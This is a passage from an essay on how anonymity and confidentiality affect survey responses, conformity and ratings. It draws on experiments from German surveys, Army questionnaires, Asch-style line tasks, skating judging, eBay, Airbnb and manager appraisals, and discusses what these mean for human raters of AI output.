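A promise of secrecy can also alert people to a danger they had not thought of. Hippler, Schwarz and Singer (1990) reported three German experiments on this in *Der Einfluß von Datenschutzzusagen auf die Teilnahmebereitschaft an Umfragen*. They reasoned that people apply the rules of ordinary conversation to a survey, so when a researcher goes out of their way to promise confidentiality, people assume there is a reason, most obviously that the questions will be embarrassing.

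In 1988, researchers approached 159 students in the canteen of the University of Mannheim about a survey on student life. One group read an invitation that did not mention confidentiality, another read a single sentence promising anonymity, and a third received a detailed assurance that referred to the data protection law and came with a leaflet about it. The stronger the assurance, the fewer students agreed to take part. To agree to the main interview, students had to sign a form with their name, address and telephone number, which probably made the promise of anonymity less convincing.

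A second experiment, with 48 students, examined how people interpreted the promise. Those who had received the leaflet expected more personal and threatening questions. They also thought their data was more likely to fall into the wrong hands, a fear the leaflet was supposed to calm. The single sentence did not have these effects.

In the third experiment, the researchers wrote to randomly chosen residents of Viernheim, a town in Hesse, about a survey called "Citizen 1988". Of those whose letter did not mention confidentiality, 41.9 per cent agreed to take part, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who received a detailed assurance of confidentiality and a leaflet. But 12 of the 14 people who agreed after receiving the leaflet returned the questionnaire, compared with only 16 of the 26 in the other group. The final response rate was 19.0 per cent with the leaflet and 25.8 per cent without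 it, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of about 60 people.

All three experiments were small and used harmless topics. West Germany had also just been through a long public argument about data protection and the 1987 census, which may have made people unusually alert to the subject. The researchers expected a different result for obviously sensitive topics, because people are already worried about those and a credible promise can remove some of the worry. This fits the small average gain for sensitive questions in *Confidentiality assurances and response*. The German experiments also do not show whether suspicious people answer less honestly. The researchers had planned to examine the quality of the answers in Viernheim, but received too few.

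### Soldiers and the Army's promise

Employees have a further reason for doubt, because the organisation that promises confidentiality may also decide their pay and promotion. In *An Investigation of Respondent Confidentiality Concerns in Army Surveys* (Savell, 1993), 40 American soldiers completed a standard Army survey that included questions about their supervisors, alcohol and drugs. The booklet promised that nobody would try to trace their answers. Afterwards, 23 soldiers said they believed this and 17 said they did not. The share of believers was almost the same in an Army-wide survey, at 58 per cent. Non-commissioned officers were the most sceptical group in the smaller study, where 8 of the 13 did not believe the promise.

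Forty soldiers from one post are weak evidence on their own, but the way they were selected probably hid some of the distrust. Savell later learned that someone had removed any "bad apples" from the list of possible participants before choosing the forty.

In group discussions, some soldiers said they thought the researchers were sincere but could not guarantee confidentiality, since the wrong person might always see a booklet or a data file. Others pointed out that anyone could work out who a respondent was by combining the answers to the background questions on rank, post, type of unit, race, sex and age. The form also asked for a Social Security number. Few soldiers could think of a legitimate reason for this, and many assumed somebody wanted to identify them. A covering letter from a three-star general repeated the promise, but most soldiers had only skimmed it, and his rank generally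 made no difference to them.

Many of the soldiers said that if they worried about being identified, they would leave out or falsify the background details, or give false answers to the sensitive questions. Both responses damage the data, and a researcher may not notice either. Few could say what they thought would happen if the Army broke its promise of anonymity, beyond vague ideas about harassment by unit leaders. Most said that they had no such worries themselves but that "some soldiers" might. That could be true, or it could be a safe way to admit to a worry in front of colleagues.

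### When doubt is justified

The share of people who doubt a promise of secrecy is a poor guide to whether they are right. Teorell and colleagues report that in 2003, 37 per cent of a random sample of Argentine voters thought party workers could find out how a person had voted. Almost the same share of Americans, 36 per cent, thought politicians, unions or employers could do so, though the questions were not identical. Dowling and colleagues attribute the American doubts largely to misunderstanding, but Argentine voters had better grounds. Their country had adopted a nominally secret ballot in 1912, but the parties still printed the ballots, and voters could bring one with them to the polling station. Party workers who lived in the same close-knit neighbourhoods were skilled at inferring which party's ballot each person had used.

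The soldiers were right about the background questions. Latanya Sweeney showed that postcode, date of birth and sex are enough to single out 87 per cent of the population of the United States. In a workplace, fewer details may be enough. Suppose a company with 400 employees asks for their site, grade and sex in an unsigned survey. With four sites and five grades, there are 40 combinations, each shared by an average of ten people. If the company also asks for one of five age bands, the average falls to two, and many employees will be the only person who fits their description.

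Ratings can also identify people. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public IMDb profiles, using only a handful of film preferences. An outsider would learn almost nothing from a single choice between two options, but a long series of ratings forms a pattern that can be matched to similar ratings someone has published under their own name.

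Free text contains many more clues, and until recently it took a skilled person hours to follow them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed that a system built on large language models can do this work for one to four dollars a person. They reported the system's recall, which is the share of people in a test whom it identifies correctly, and its precision, which is the share of its identifications that are correct.

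Their largest test of this system used 338 people who wrote under usernames on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. All had linked their profile to their real identity on LinkedIn, so the researchers knew the right answers. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers before giving the system a description of each person. It identified 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, a recall of 67 per cent and a precision of 90 per cent. For the others it mostly gave no answer.

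A second test used real interviews. The AI company Anthropic had removed some identifying details from interviews with 125 scientists about how they used AI, then published the transcripts. Lermen and colleagues tried the system on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. It named 11, and the researchers judged nine correct, which is 27 per cent of the 33 scientists and 82 per cent of those named. They had no list of participants to check against, and they acknowledge that the true figures are uncertain. Tianshi Li had earlier identified six of 24 scientists from the same set of interviews.

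These results do not mean that every anonymous writer can be identified. People who link a forum account to LinkedIn are not trying to hide, and they probably reveal more about themselves than people who are. Scientists who describe a particular project have often published a paper about it, which makes them easier to identify. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across different film discussions with a recall of only 2.8 per cent at 99 per cent precision. But participants cannot easily judge which of these groups they resemble, and their text stays available for better systems to analyse later.

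### Promises after re-identification

As more people learn that software can recognise them from what they write, promises of anonymity may reassure them less. None of the studies above tests this inference. A researcher can promise not to trace anyone, but cannot promise this for everyone who may later obtain the text. Some of Savell's soldiers already reasoned this way, trusting the researchers' intentions but still doubting the guarantee. If such reasoning becomes common, respondents will feel more identifiable even when researchers keep every promise.

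Such doubt may not become common. Many people will never hear of the research, and others will assume that nobody would bother to look for them. In *Experimental Studies of Disclosure Risk, Disclosure Harm, Topic Sensitivity, and Survey Participation*, Couper, Singer and colleagues studied a related question, whether people would take part in a survey, by varying what they read about the risk and possible harm of disclosure. They did this first with imaginary surveys and then with a real one sent by post. Participation rates would not reveal whether people who take part answer more cautiously, as some of the soldiers said they would.

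Researchers who say nothing about the risk therefore promise more anonymity than they can deliver. But if they explain in detail how someone might identify a participant, they may get the reaction that the Mannheim students had to the leaflet, and make people wary of questions that would not otherwise have troubled them.

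## Conformity that remains when nobody is watching

Even people who fully trust a promise of anonymity may keep answering as a group would like. They may think the group knows better, have adopted its standards as their own, or feel that they belong to it. Since the 1930s psychologists have tried to separate these causes, mostly with tasks much simpler than voting or rating.

### Other people's answers as evidence

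Solomon Asch asked male college students to match a line on one card with one of three lines on another. Each student sat among about eight others who were secretly working for Asch. Everyone called out their answers in turn, with the student second to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all chose the same wrong line, which was too long or too short by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) reported that 123 students gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of the 12 trials in which the rest of the group answered wrongly. The 37 students who judged line lengths without hearing anyone else were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. About a quarter of the 123 made no errors, and roughly as many made eight or more.

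In a variation with 14 students, each student arrived late, and the experimenter told him that he could no longer join the spoken round but could write his answers down. He still heard the others' answers. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent, about a third of the original rate. When the majority chose the line furthest from the right length, no student copied it any more. Those who erred all picked the other wrong line, which was less inaccurate, as if to compromise with the group.

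These written answers were not anonymous. All but one of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. They said this had not affected them, but Asch gave their denials little weight because people in his experiments tended to underestimate how much their circumstances had helped them stay independent. Some of the remaining errors may therefore have come from a wish to look sensible to the experimenter.

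Deutsch and Gerard came closer to anonymity. In their face-to-face version, three accomplices sat with the student. In the anonymous version, four students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Lights on a panel appeared to show each student the other three's answers, but a hidden accomplice controlled the lights. Each student judged one series while the lines were visible and another from memory, and the others gave wrong answers, or seemed to, on 24 trials in all.

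| Condition | Students | Mean errors out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 13 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, after writing own answer on an erasable pad | 11 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing own answer on paper | 11 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, competing as a team | 15 | 12.47 |

Deutsch and Gerard found that anonymity alone reduced errors by only about a sixth. They concluded that students were using other people's answers as evidence about the lengths of the lines. They pointed out that a person would also correct a judgement to match a trusted measuring instrument, even though doing so could not win anyone's approval.

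The experiment probably understates how much anonymity can reduce conformity, because many students did not realise they were anonymous. For them, the partition only hid the disapproving looks of the people they disagreed with. The size of the difference between the groups is also uncertain, because each had only 13 students.

Larger collections of experiments show even less benefit from secrecy. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 experiments that used the line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. They expected less conformity when the majority would not learn a person's answer, but found no significant difference. However, only 14 of the experiments hid the answer. When they kept only experiments that used the lines from Asch's main study, or close copies of them, and removed four outlying results, hiding the answer was associated with less conformity.

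Bond (2005), in *Group size and conformity*, analysed a largely overlapping set of 125 experiments and found broadly similar conformity whether answers were public or private. In some experiments, people sat in separate booths and saw the answers of three others. After adjustment for other differences between the experiments, the majority's influence averaged 0.99 standard deviations both when the others would see the person's reply (17 experiments) and when they would not (5 experiments).

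These averages come from different experiments run by different people, so other differences between the experiments could hide an effect of secrecy. Asch's variation and Deutsch and Gerard's experiment compare similar students doing the same task, but they are much smaller. The researcher could also still see the answers in the "private" experiments. The averages are therefore good evidence that much of the conformity often remains when answers are hidden from the majority, but they do not show what complete anonymity would do.

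Bond found that when people answered privately in booths, they conformed more as the majority grew, as one would expect if they counted each extra person as further evidence. When the majority would see their answers, its size made little difference. In four experiments where people sat with the majority but answered privately, larger majorities had less influence, perhaps because so many people making the same obvious mistake aroused suspicion.

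In *Impact of Contextual and Personal Determinants on Online Social Conformity*, Wijenayake, van Berkel and colleagues tested the same kind of influence in an online quiz, using questions more like those a rater might face. They gave 50 people 34 multiple-choice questions, half factual and half on matters of opinion. Participants chose an answer and stated their confidence in it, then saw a made-up bar chart of how others had answered and could change their minds.

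Seventy-eight per cent of participants switched to the displayed majority at least once, but they switched on only 13 per cent of the occasions when the chart put them in a minority (118 of 900). The rate was 22 per cent for factual questions and 4 per cent for questions that asked for an opinion. People who switched had been less confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 58 out of 100, compared with 80 among those who did not.

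This pattern suggests that participants mostly wanted to answer correctly. In interviews, one said that the majority was the only source of information on unfamiliar subjects. Another said they would not change an opinion in the quiz but would want to fit in with a group in the same room. Earlier studies that Wijenayake and colleagues cite found more conformity on opinions than on facts, so how conformity differs between the two may depend on the setting.

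The quiz does not measure the effect of anonymity, because nobody took it in front of a group and a researcher supervised each session. The study also had no control group that could revise its answers without seeing a chart, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. The researchers had used answers from a pilot study to make the invented majorities plausible, so on factual questions people who switched may often have been correcting a mistake.

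Two other studies suggest that people conform less online than face to face, but still conform to some extent. Marco Cinnirella and Ben Green found this when they compared an anonymous computer version of the line task with a face-to-face one, according to Wijenayake and colleagues. In an undergraduate project, *Investigating Conformity in Online Behaviour using an Asch Style Line Judgement Task* (Baker, 2022), 93 people who saw invented tallies of other people's answers had an error rate of 8 per cent. Some of the lines were nearly or exactly equal, so some of these errors may have been ordinary misjudgement.

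Following others can make an individual's answer more accurate while making the collected answers less useful. If nine raters copy the first, the ten ratings contain only one independent judgement.

### Standards people take home

People can also keep a group's standard after the group has gone. In the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif studied this with an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. People gave widely different answers when asked how far it moved, but their estimates converged when they judged it together. When Sherif later tested them alone, they stayed close to the range they had settled on as a group.

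Hendry's *Small-group Conformity and Political Attitudes* cites Sherif's work as evidence that even brief contact can influence people weeks or months later. John Rohrer and colleagues reported in 1954 that a group's standard could last a year. In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell planted accomplices who gave very high estimates, then replaced the members of each group one at a time. People who had never met the accomplices continued to pass on their influence for several rounds of replacement. It eventually faded as each newcomer moved the group slightly back towards the estimates people give when judging alone.

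Influence can easily last with the illusion of a moving light, because the light does not really move and nobody has any reason to care how far it seems to. A rater with medical experience may return more quickly to an earlier opinion about medical advice. But the experiments show that people can still use a standard they learned from others when they judge alone, long after any pressure has ended.

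Hendry proposed distinguishing lasting changes of opinion from temporary concessions by asking people for their opinion in private, then in front of a group that unanimously disagrees, and then in private again. Someone who gives in to the group and then returns to the first answer was falsifying a preference. If they keep the new answer, they may have adopted it, but they could also be trying to look consistent to the researcher.

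In Hendry's experiment on equality between social groups, people who had privately opposed equality were more likely to change their answer when the group disagreed, while those who had privately supported it hardly changed when the group opposed them. The supporters may have held their view as a conviction, and they may also have worried about disapproval outside the laboratory, where opposing equality is riskier than supporting it. Hendry does not assume that the first private answer was free of social pressure, since people arrive with a sense of what they are supposed to say.

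Norms that people follow in private can also protect independent judgement. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, some anonymous students first wrote their own answer on an erasable pad. The researchers made it clear that nobody else would ever know this answer, so any pressure to stick to it had to come from the students themselves. These students made an average of 3.90 errors, compared with 5.92 for those who wrote nothing. The pad may also have helped by keeping students from misremembering their first judgement.

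Writing on ordinary paper reduced errors to 1.37, even though the sheets were unsigned and the researchers had said they would not collect them. Deutsch and Gerard suspect that the students felt others could see what they had written. If so, feeling observed made them more independent, because they wanted others to see them stand by their own answer.

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus made a related distinction between two ways people describe themselves too favorably. In impression management, they knowingly adjust their answers for an audience. In self-deception, they believe the flattering answer. His questionnaire measures impression management by whether people say, for example, that they never swear, and self-deception by whether they say, for example, that they never regret their decisions. In a 1984 study, he found that public disclosure, compared with anonymity, raised impression management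 scores more than self-deception scores.

One would expect this, because when the audience leaves, people can stop pretending more easily than they can drop a sincere belief. However, a person who claims never to swear may be telling the truth, so an impression management score that stays high under anonymity does not prove that the person is still pretending.

### Anonymous members of a group

The highest error count in the table comes from an anonymous condition. Deutsch and Gerard told these students that their group of four was competing with others and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets. The students made errors on more than half of the 24 trials, twice as many as other anonymous students and far more than students who sat face to face with strangers. Seven of the 15 mentioned, without being asked, that they had felt an obligation to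 the other members, while none of the anonymous students outside a team did.

Conforming was a strange way to meet an obligation to the group, since every wrong answer reduced the group's chance of winning. Members may have conformed partly because the prize made the others seem more careful, and so more worth following. Because no team answered face to face, the experiment cannot show whether anonymity contributed to the conformity or merely failed to prevent it.

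According to the social identity model of deindividuation, anonymity can contribute to conformity. Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes set out the model in 1995 as an alternative to an older theory, in which anonymous people in a crowd lose their sense of self and, with it, their restraint. In the newer model, they begin to think of themselves as members of a group instead of as separate individuals. Members who cannot see one another notice fewer differences between individuals. They follow the group's norms more closely if their membership is already on their minds, but anonymity leaves them freer to differ if they are thinking of themselves as individuals.

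In the model, the effect of anonymity also depends on who the audience is. People hidden from a powerful opposing group can more safely express views that group would punish. Hiding them from their own group removes some pressure but also some support, which may matter if they need allies before they dare to speak.

Spears, Martin Lea and Stephen Lee tested the main prediction in 1990 by having students discuss social issues by computer in groups of three. Some groups sat in one room, and in others each student sat in a separate room. The researchers encouraged students to think of themselves either as a group or as individuals. Opinions moved furthest towards the group's norm among students who sat apart and thought of themselves as a group.

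Two meta-analyses broadly support the model. In 1998, Postmes and Spears combined 60 studies and found that anonymity and similar conditions had only a small average effect on behaviour that breaks general social norms, and that the effect varied greatly between studies. The norms of the particular situation better predicted what people did. Guanxiong Huang and Kang Li later combined studies of online groups and found that anonymity was associated with more conformity to group norms on average. They also examined whether the effect depended on the kind of anonymity (being unseen or being nameless) and on the presence of another group.

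Evidence from the line task also suggests that group membership matters. In the American experiments that Bond and Smith analysed, people conformed about a fifth of a standard deviation less when the majority belonged to a different group. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers added other countries and measures of their culture to the analysis. People conformed about as much to friends as to strangers, perhaps because students already see other students as people like themselves.

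Most studies of the model concern people who cannot see one another while they communicate. A voter in a booth or a person filling in an unsigned questionnaire is also hidden, but receives no messages from the group at that moment. At Berkeley, where students shared a campus identity, the anonymous vote produced far more support for the stigmatised option than the public one did. If anonymity also strengthened the students' sense of belonging, that had less effect on the vote than removing the audience did.

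The two effects could be closer in size where an honest answer carries little risk. Suppose a company replaces its raters' names with numbers but addresses them as members of its safety team. The raters have less reason to fear a supervisor, but the instructions keep reminding them what members of the team are supposed to value. If few of them feared the supervisor to begin with, then under the model they might mark the cautious answer more often than they did under their own names.

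### Is an internalised norm a distortion?

Suppose two raters work in secret and never see anyone else's marks. Ruth finds a cruel joke funnier than a gentle one but marks the gentle one as better. Her parents taught her not to laugh at other people's misfortunes, and when she thinks about it, she is glad they did. Tom marks down an answer written in the dialect of his home region because his teachers taught him that it sounds ignorant. If somebody pointed this out, he would wish he had judged differently.

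One view is that both marks express what the raters prefer. Nobody threatened them, and neither hid an opinion. Every preference has a history, so Ruth's having got hers from her parents is no reason to discount it. Kuran's secret-ballot definition of a private preference leads to the same result. This view also prevents researchers from replacing people's answers with guesses about what they would have said after a better upbringing.

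This view describes Ruth well but gives an odd account of Tom, because it treats a judgement he would reject as his preference. Its supporters can reply that he has not yet rejected that judgement, and that people often keep acting on prejudices they disown. A company that only wants to predict which answers Tom will choose tomorrow should leave his mark as it is. But a company that wants to know how a good answer should sound will mistake his teachers' prejudice for his own considered opinion if it relies on that mark.

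On the opposite view, both marks are distorted because they came from a social rule rather than the raters' own response to the text. This explains what went wrong with Tom, but it also implies that Ruth really prefers cruelty and that her decency distorts her rating. Supporters might say that her amusement shows which joke is funnier, while her mark shows which is better. That distinction is sensible, but it makes the norm part of her judgment about which joke is better. The view is also too broad, because people learn from others what counts as clear, polite or funny. If all of that is distortion, there is no undistorted rating for secrecy to reveal.

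Bond and Smith similarly question the word "conformity", which they suggest reflects a Western belief that people should say what they think. Where people value harmony more highly, someone who agrees in public but disagrees in private may be showing tact. Tact differs from Ruth's case because it needs an audience, but it shows that people can knowingly say something they don't believe and still approve of having said it.

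People may also go along with others when nobody is watching simply because they care what those others want. Bopp, Schnedler and Vadovič, in *Conformism of the Minorities*, asked groups of three to vote anonymously between options such as dark and milk chocolate. After seeing the result, those in the minority could accept it or try to get their own way. Of these, 20.5 per cent went along with the majority but voted for their original choice again in a new group, which showed that their own preference had not changed. Minority members accepted the result much more often when any member could veto the group's choice (48.1 per cent) than when the researchers picked one member at random to decide (16.5 per cent).

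Bopp and colleagues attribute this to concern for the other members, but a belief that the majority should get its way would explain it equally well. On either explanation, a person can prefer dark chocolate and also prefer that the group have the milk chocolate it voted for. Both preferences are real, so it would be wrong to treat the second as a distorted report of the first. The same question arises when people choose more fairly because they know an AI will learn from their choices.

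On a third view, a norm is part of a person's preference if they would endorse it on reflection. This view draws on an idea that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt developed in 1971, that people have desires about their own desires and can be glad of some and wish to be rid of others. Unlike the other two views, it explains why Ruth's norm is part of her preference while Tom's distorts his.

But reflection also depends on upbringing. Tom's teachers might have taught him to defend their view of dialect as well as to share it, and he would then endorse the norm sincerely. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Hendry discusses, giving an answer in public also makes a person more likely to believe it. A rater who follows a guideline for months may end up endorsing it only because they have followed it.

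A stricter test is whether the person would still endorse the norm after learning how they came to hold it and hearing the case against it. Ruth probably would, because the reasons against mocking people do not depend on who taught them to her. If Tom defended his teachers' view, he might give it up once he learned how many educated people speak his dialect. Other cases will stay undecided, since people can hear the same objections and reach different conclusions. Even so, reflective endorsement seems the best of the three standards, because it allows for social influence without accepting all of its results.

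Researchers cannot apply this standard with a secret ballot. Ruth's and Tom's marks look alike in the data, and each would probably give the same mark again under perfect anonymity. To tell the marks apart, researchers would have to ask the raters for their reasons. Asking brings back an audience, and Tom may not want an interviewer to know that he looks down on the way his own family speaks.

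## What is lost when raters cannot be held to account

Asking anonymous raters to explain their marks would expose them to an audience again, but it would also give them a reason to think before they answered. A rater whose name appears beside each mark may shift it towards what colleagues approve of, but may also read more carefully and hesitate to favour a friend. Removing the name weakens all of these effects, so whether the ratings improve depends on which of them mattered most.

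### Careless answers

Yphtach Lelkes, Jon Krosnick and colleagues tested this trade-off in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* (2012), which reports three studies comparing college students who answered questions completely anonymously with others who did not. Anonymity sometimes led students to admit to more undesirable attributes. But the researchers also checked answers against facts they could establish themselves, and found that anonymity consistently made the answers less accurate. It also increased "satisficing", the survey researchers' term for giving whatever answer is good enough to get past the question.

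Their explanation is that being identifiable gives people a reason to be precise as well as to look good, and complete anonymity weakens both reasons. When few people have anything to hide, anonymity does little to make answers more honest but can still make them less careful. Students in a study have no stake in the results, so these experiments may overstate how careless a voter or a committed reviewer would become. Paid raters who work through hundreds of similar items may behave more like the students.

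The result seems to conflict with the checks against university records and biological tests, where more private methods brought answers closer to the truth. But those checks required researchers to link each answer to a person's record or sample, at least by a code, so respondents had privacy from an interviewer or people nearby but not complete anonymity. Political scientists have found that people make fewer false claims of having voted if they are told beforehand that researchers will check public records. Some of the benefit of secrecy may therefore be available without giving up the ability to check answers.

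Carelessness and conformity also damage a set of ratings in different ways. In an invented example, the fair score for an answer is 4. Named raters score it half a point too high on average because of conformity, and their individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Anonymous raters have no such bias, but they are careless and their standard deviation is 2. The expected squared error of the average of n ratings is

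0.25 + 1/n for named raters, and 4/n for anonymous raters.

With three ratings per item, the named raters have the lower error, at 0.58 against 1.33 for the anonymous raters. The two groups are equal with 12 ratings, and with 100 the anonymous raters do much better, at 0.04 against 0.26. Averaging more ratings reduces the random errors that come from the anonymous raters' carelessness, but not the bias that the named raters share. This favours anonymity when many people rate each item, provided that careless raters answer at random. If they all tick the first option or choose the longer text, their errors will not cancel.

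### Favouritism among skating judges

Anonymity can also protect careful raters who favor a particular competitor. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French judge said she had been pressed to support the Russian pair in figure skating, and officials eventually gave the Canadian pair a gold medal as well. The International Skating Union, which governs the sport, then stopped revealing which judge had given which mark. Judges could no longer prove that they had voted as promised, and national federations could no longer punish them for honest votes. But journalists and rival teams could no longer check individual judges' marks for favoritism.

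The economist Eric Zitzewitz, who argued in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (2014) that skating had got it wrong, studied the effect of the reform by estimating how much a skater gained from having a judge of the same nationality on the panel. He could still do this under anonymity because the judges' names were public, even though nobody could match them to the marks. The estimated gain, which includes the effects of both the judge's own favouritism and any votes traded with other judges, rose slightly after the reform.

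The skating authorities had hoped anonymity would reduce favouritism, but favouritism rose slightly, which counts against anonymity as a cure for vote trading. This is weaker evidence that anonymity made matters worse, because the rise was small and the sport also changed its scoring system. Zitzewitz published his estimates before the union voted in 2016 to name the judges again, so they do not show whether favouritism then declined.

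Zitzewitz's comparison of figure skating with ski jumping suggests that making judges' marks public would not, alone, have prevented favouritism. Judges in both sports favoured athletes from their own countries. In ski jumping, the other judges tended to compensate, and a biased judge was less likely to be chosen for the Olympics. In figure skating, a biased judge was more likely to be chosen. Zitzewitz linked this difference to the selection process, since a central body chose the judges in ski jumping and national federations chose them in skating. A federation that can see its judge's marks may reward favouritism that outsiders would condemn.

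### Retaliation on eBay

Until spring 2007, buyers and sellers on eBay could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and the site published each rating immediately. A buyer who complained could expect a complaint in return. This retaliation could hurt buyers who also sold, because a bad rating received as a buyer counted against them as sellers. About 65 per cent of traders in one large sample had done both.

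Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined some 700,000 transactions and found that traders responded to each other's ratings. Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70 per cent of the time. If they had decided independently, both would have left one in 49 per cent of transactions, but both did so in about 64 per cent. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.35 when the buyer rated second and 0.88 when the seller did. Where both sides complained, the seller had rated second in more than 85 per cent of cases.

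Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2 per cent of the transactions in which both sides left ratings. But the threat can work even when retaliation is rare, because buyers who fear it keep quiet. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21 per cent of purchases. In their own American data, only 1.4 per cent of buyers' ratings were anything other than positive.

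One remedy considered was a "blind" system that would hide both ratings until each side had submitted one or the deadline had passed. The other was to keep the open ratings and let buyers add a second, more detailed rating that sellers could not answer. Either remedy might have led people to record fewer satisfactory trades, because the habit of returning a favour encouraged them to leave ratings. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers left ratings, they did so after about 41 per cent of purchases.

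To compare the remedies, the researchers ran a laboratory market with 192 students. In each round, three buyers bid for an item, and the winner's payment went to the seller automatically. The seller then chose the item's quality, from 0 to 100 per cent, and kept more money by choosing a lower quality. Buyers could not cheat, so any negative rating from a seller was retaliation.

| | Open ratings | Blind ratings | Open ratings plus a protected one |
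|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who gave an ordinary rating (%) | about 80 | 68 | 77 |
| Sellers who gave a rating (%) | about 60 | 34 | 57 |
| Correlation between the two sides' ordinary ratings | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Gains from trade, compared with open ratings | – | +16% | +27% |

Buyers became stricter about goods of middling quality under both alternatives. With open ratings, a seller with a score of 10 had about a 50 per cent chance of supplying high quality. Under either alternative the chance was about 80 per cent, so the same score was more informative to buyers. Only the 27 per cent gain was statistically significant.

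In 2007 eBay added a rating that let buyers give one to five stars for things like the accuracy of the description and the speed of delivery. Sellers saw only their averages, and only after they had at least ten ratings. The probability that a seller gave a buyer a negative rating was 0.468 when the buyer had openly given one, but 0.004 when the buyer had given the lowest stars along with an openly positive rating. Sellers evidently could not work out, or did not try to work out, who had lowered their average.

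The two ratings also show how the same person judged the same purchase for different audiences. About 15 per cent of buyers who gave an average of one star openly rated the transaction as positive, as did 30 per cent of those who gave two stars. Some may have misread the scale, but Bolton and colleagues think it plausible that others were hiding a complaint from the seller. If so, the ratings show preference falsification by individual buyers, which the comparison of separate groups at Berkeley could not reveal.

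The eBay star ratings that Bolton and colleagues call anonymous are confidential in the terms used here. Sellers could not see who gave them, but eBay had to know, because it averaged each buyer's ratings of a seller before combining them with other buyers' ratings. EBay also disregarded ordinary ratings from members who left the site soon after giving them, and it had long allowed members to rate only people they had traded with. Without a check of this kind, one person can pose as many, which also makes it possible to manipulate leaderboards that rank AI systems by anonymous votes.

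### Reviews of hosts and guests on Airbnb

On Airbnb, where people rent homes to travellers, hosts and guests review each other. Until 2014, either could read the other's review before writing their own. In a randomised experiment that year, the company hid the reviews that some hosts and guests wrote about each other until both had submitted one or a fixed time had passed. It then adopted this system for everyone, with a limit of 14 days.

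*Tit for Tat?* (Holtz and Fradkin, 2020) reports that when reviews were hidden, guests wrote reviews with negative text 12 per cent more often and hosts did so 17 per cent more often. Yet guests gave 31 per cent fewer one-star ratings, which makes sense if many of those ratings had been retaliation against a critical host. Hiding the reviews led to more mild criticism but less of the harshest, so a researcher who counted only the lowest ratings would have concluded that people had become less candid.

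The average rating from guests fell by only 0.25 per cent, or roughly a hundredth of a star. One reason may be that the reviews were hidden only briefly, so the host would soon read the guest's opinion with the guest's name on it. A delay prevents retaliation in the review itself, but it doesn't remove the awkwardness of criticising someone who has just hosted you.

Concealment also led more people to write reviews on Airbnb, partly because they were curious to see what the other side had written, and writing their own review was the quickest way to read it. In the eBay laboratory market, concealment had reduced participation because students had to pay a small fee to leave a rating, so the design of the system matters as much as the secrecy.

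The more candid reviews did not measurably improve the market. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that reviewers retaliated less and returned fewer favours, but that adverse selection, in which poor listings attract bookings because guests cannot tell them from good ones, did not fall. This is unsurprising because the ratings changed so little.

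*More Reviews May Not Help* (2021) describes another Airbnb experiment, this one on guests who had not bothered to leave a review. From April 2014 to May 2016, Airbnb offered a $25 coupon for a review to guests who had stayed at listings with no reviews yet and had gone many days without writing one. According to Holtz and Fradkin, the coupon raised the review rate by 70 per cent and reduced the rate of five-star reviews by eight percentage points. Guests who did not review unprompted had been less satisfied than those who did, so paying them for reviews might be expected to give a more accurate picture.

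When guests were paid to review listings, guests and listings became less well matched. In *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, Fradkin explains that this was probably because the paid reviews, although more negative, followed the quality of the listing less closely than the voluntary ones. These guests were not anonymous, so the experiment did not test secrecy directly. But like the student questionnaires, it shows that less flattering answers are not necessarily more accurate. It also shows that a name on a review does not make an indifferent person careful if nobody checks the review.

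### Rating a manager

In a 1994 study, David Antonioni compared named and anonymous ratings that employees gave their managers. The managers would read the results, and an employee who gave a poor rating might fear losing a pay rise or a good assignment. Employees who gave their names rated their managers higher than anonymous employees did, and were less comfortable with the process. Managers had a better opinion of the process when they knew who had said what.

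Fear of the manager could explain the difference in ratings, but nobody had an independent measure of how good the managers were. Anonymous employees may have been more honest, or some may have used anonymity to retaliate. The managers preferred named comments, perhaps because they wanted to control critics, or perhaps because a manager who reads "communicates badly" can do little about it without knowing which conversation went wrong.

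Pressure to be kind also affects ratings given by the more powerful party. Bolton and colleagues mention research on staff appraisal, which has repeatedly found that supervisors give lenient ratings and bunch them together. On the freelance marketplace Upwork, clients' ratings of the freelancers they hire rose steadily from 2005 until, by 2014, 80.7 per cent were between 4.75 and 5 stars. Holtz and Fradkin explain that a bad public rating can lose a freelancer future work, so clients feel bad about giving one. As ratings rise, a score that was once respectable becomes damaging, and clients avoid giving that too.

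Private feedback on freelancers did not rise in the same way. Clients had little to fear from freelancers, so the pressure to be lenient came mostly from concern for them. Because future employers could not see this feedback, an honest answer did the freelancer no harm. If only the client's name had been hidden, honest answers would still have harmed freelancers, and clients would have kept much of their reason to be lenient.

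### What the rater has to fear

In these cases, secrecy helped most when the person rated could punish the rater and had a reason to. Sellers on eBay answered buyers' complaints with complaints of their own, and hiding the rating from sellers almost ended this. For the same reason, American courts have increasingly kept jurors' names secret since the 1977 trial of the leader of a large drug network when jurors might fear retaliation from the defendant, though those jurors still have to defend their opinions to one another.

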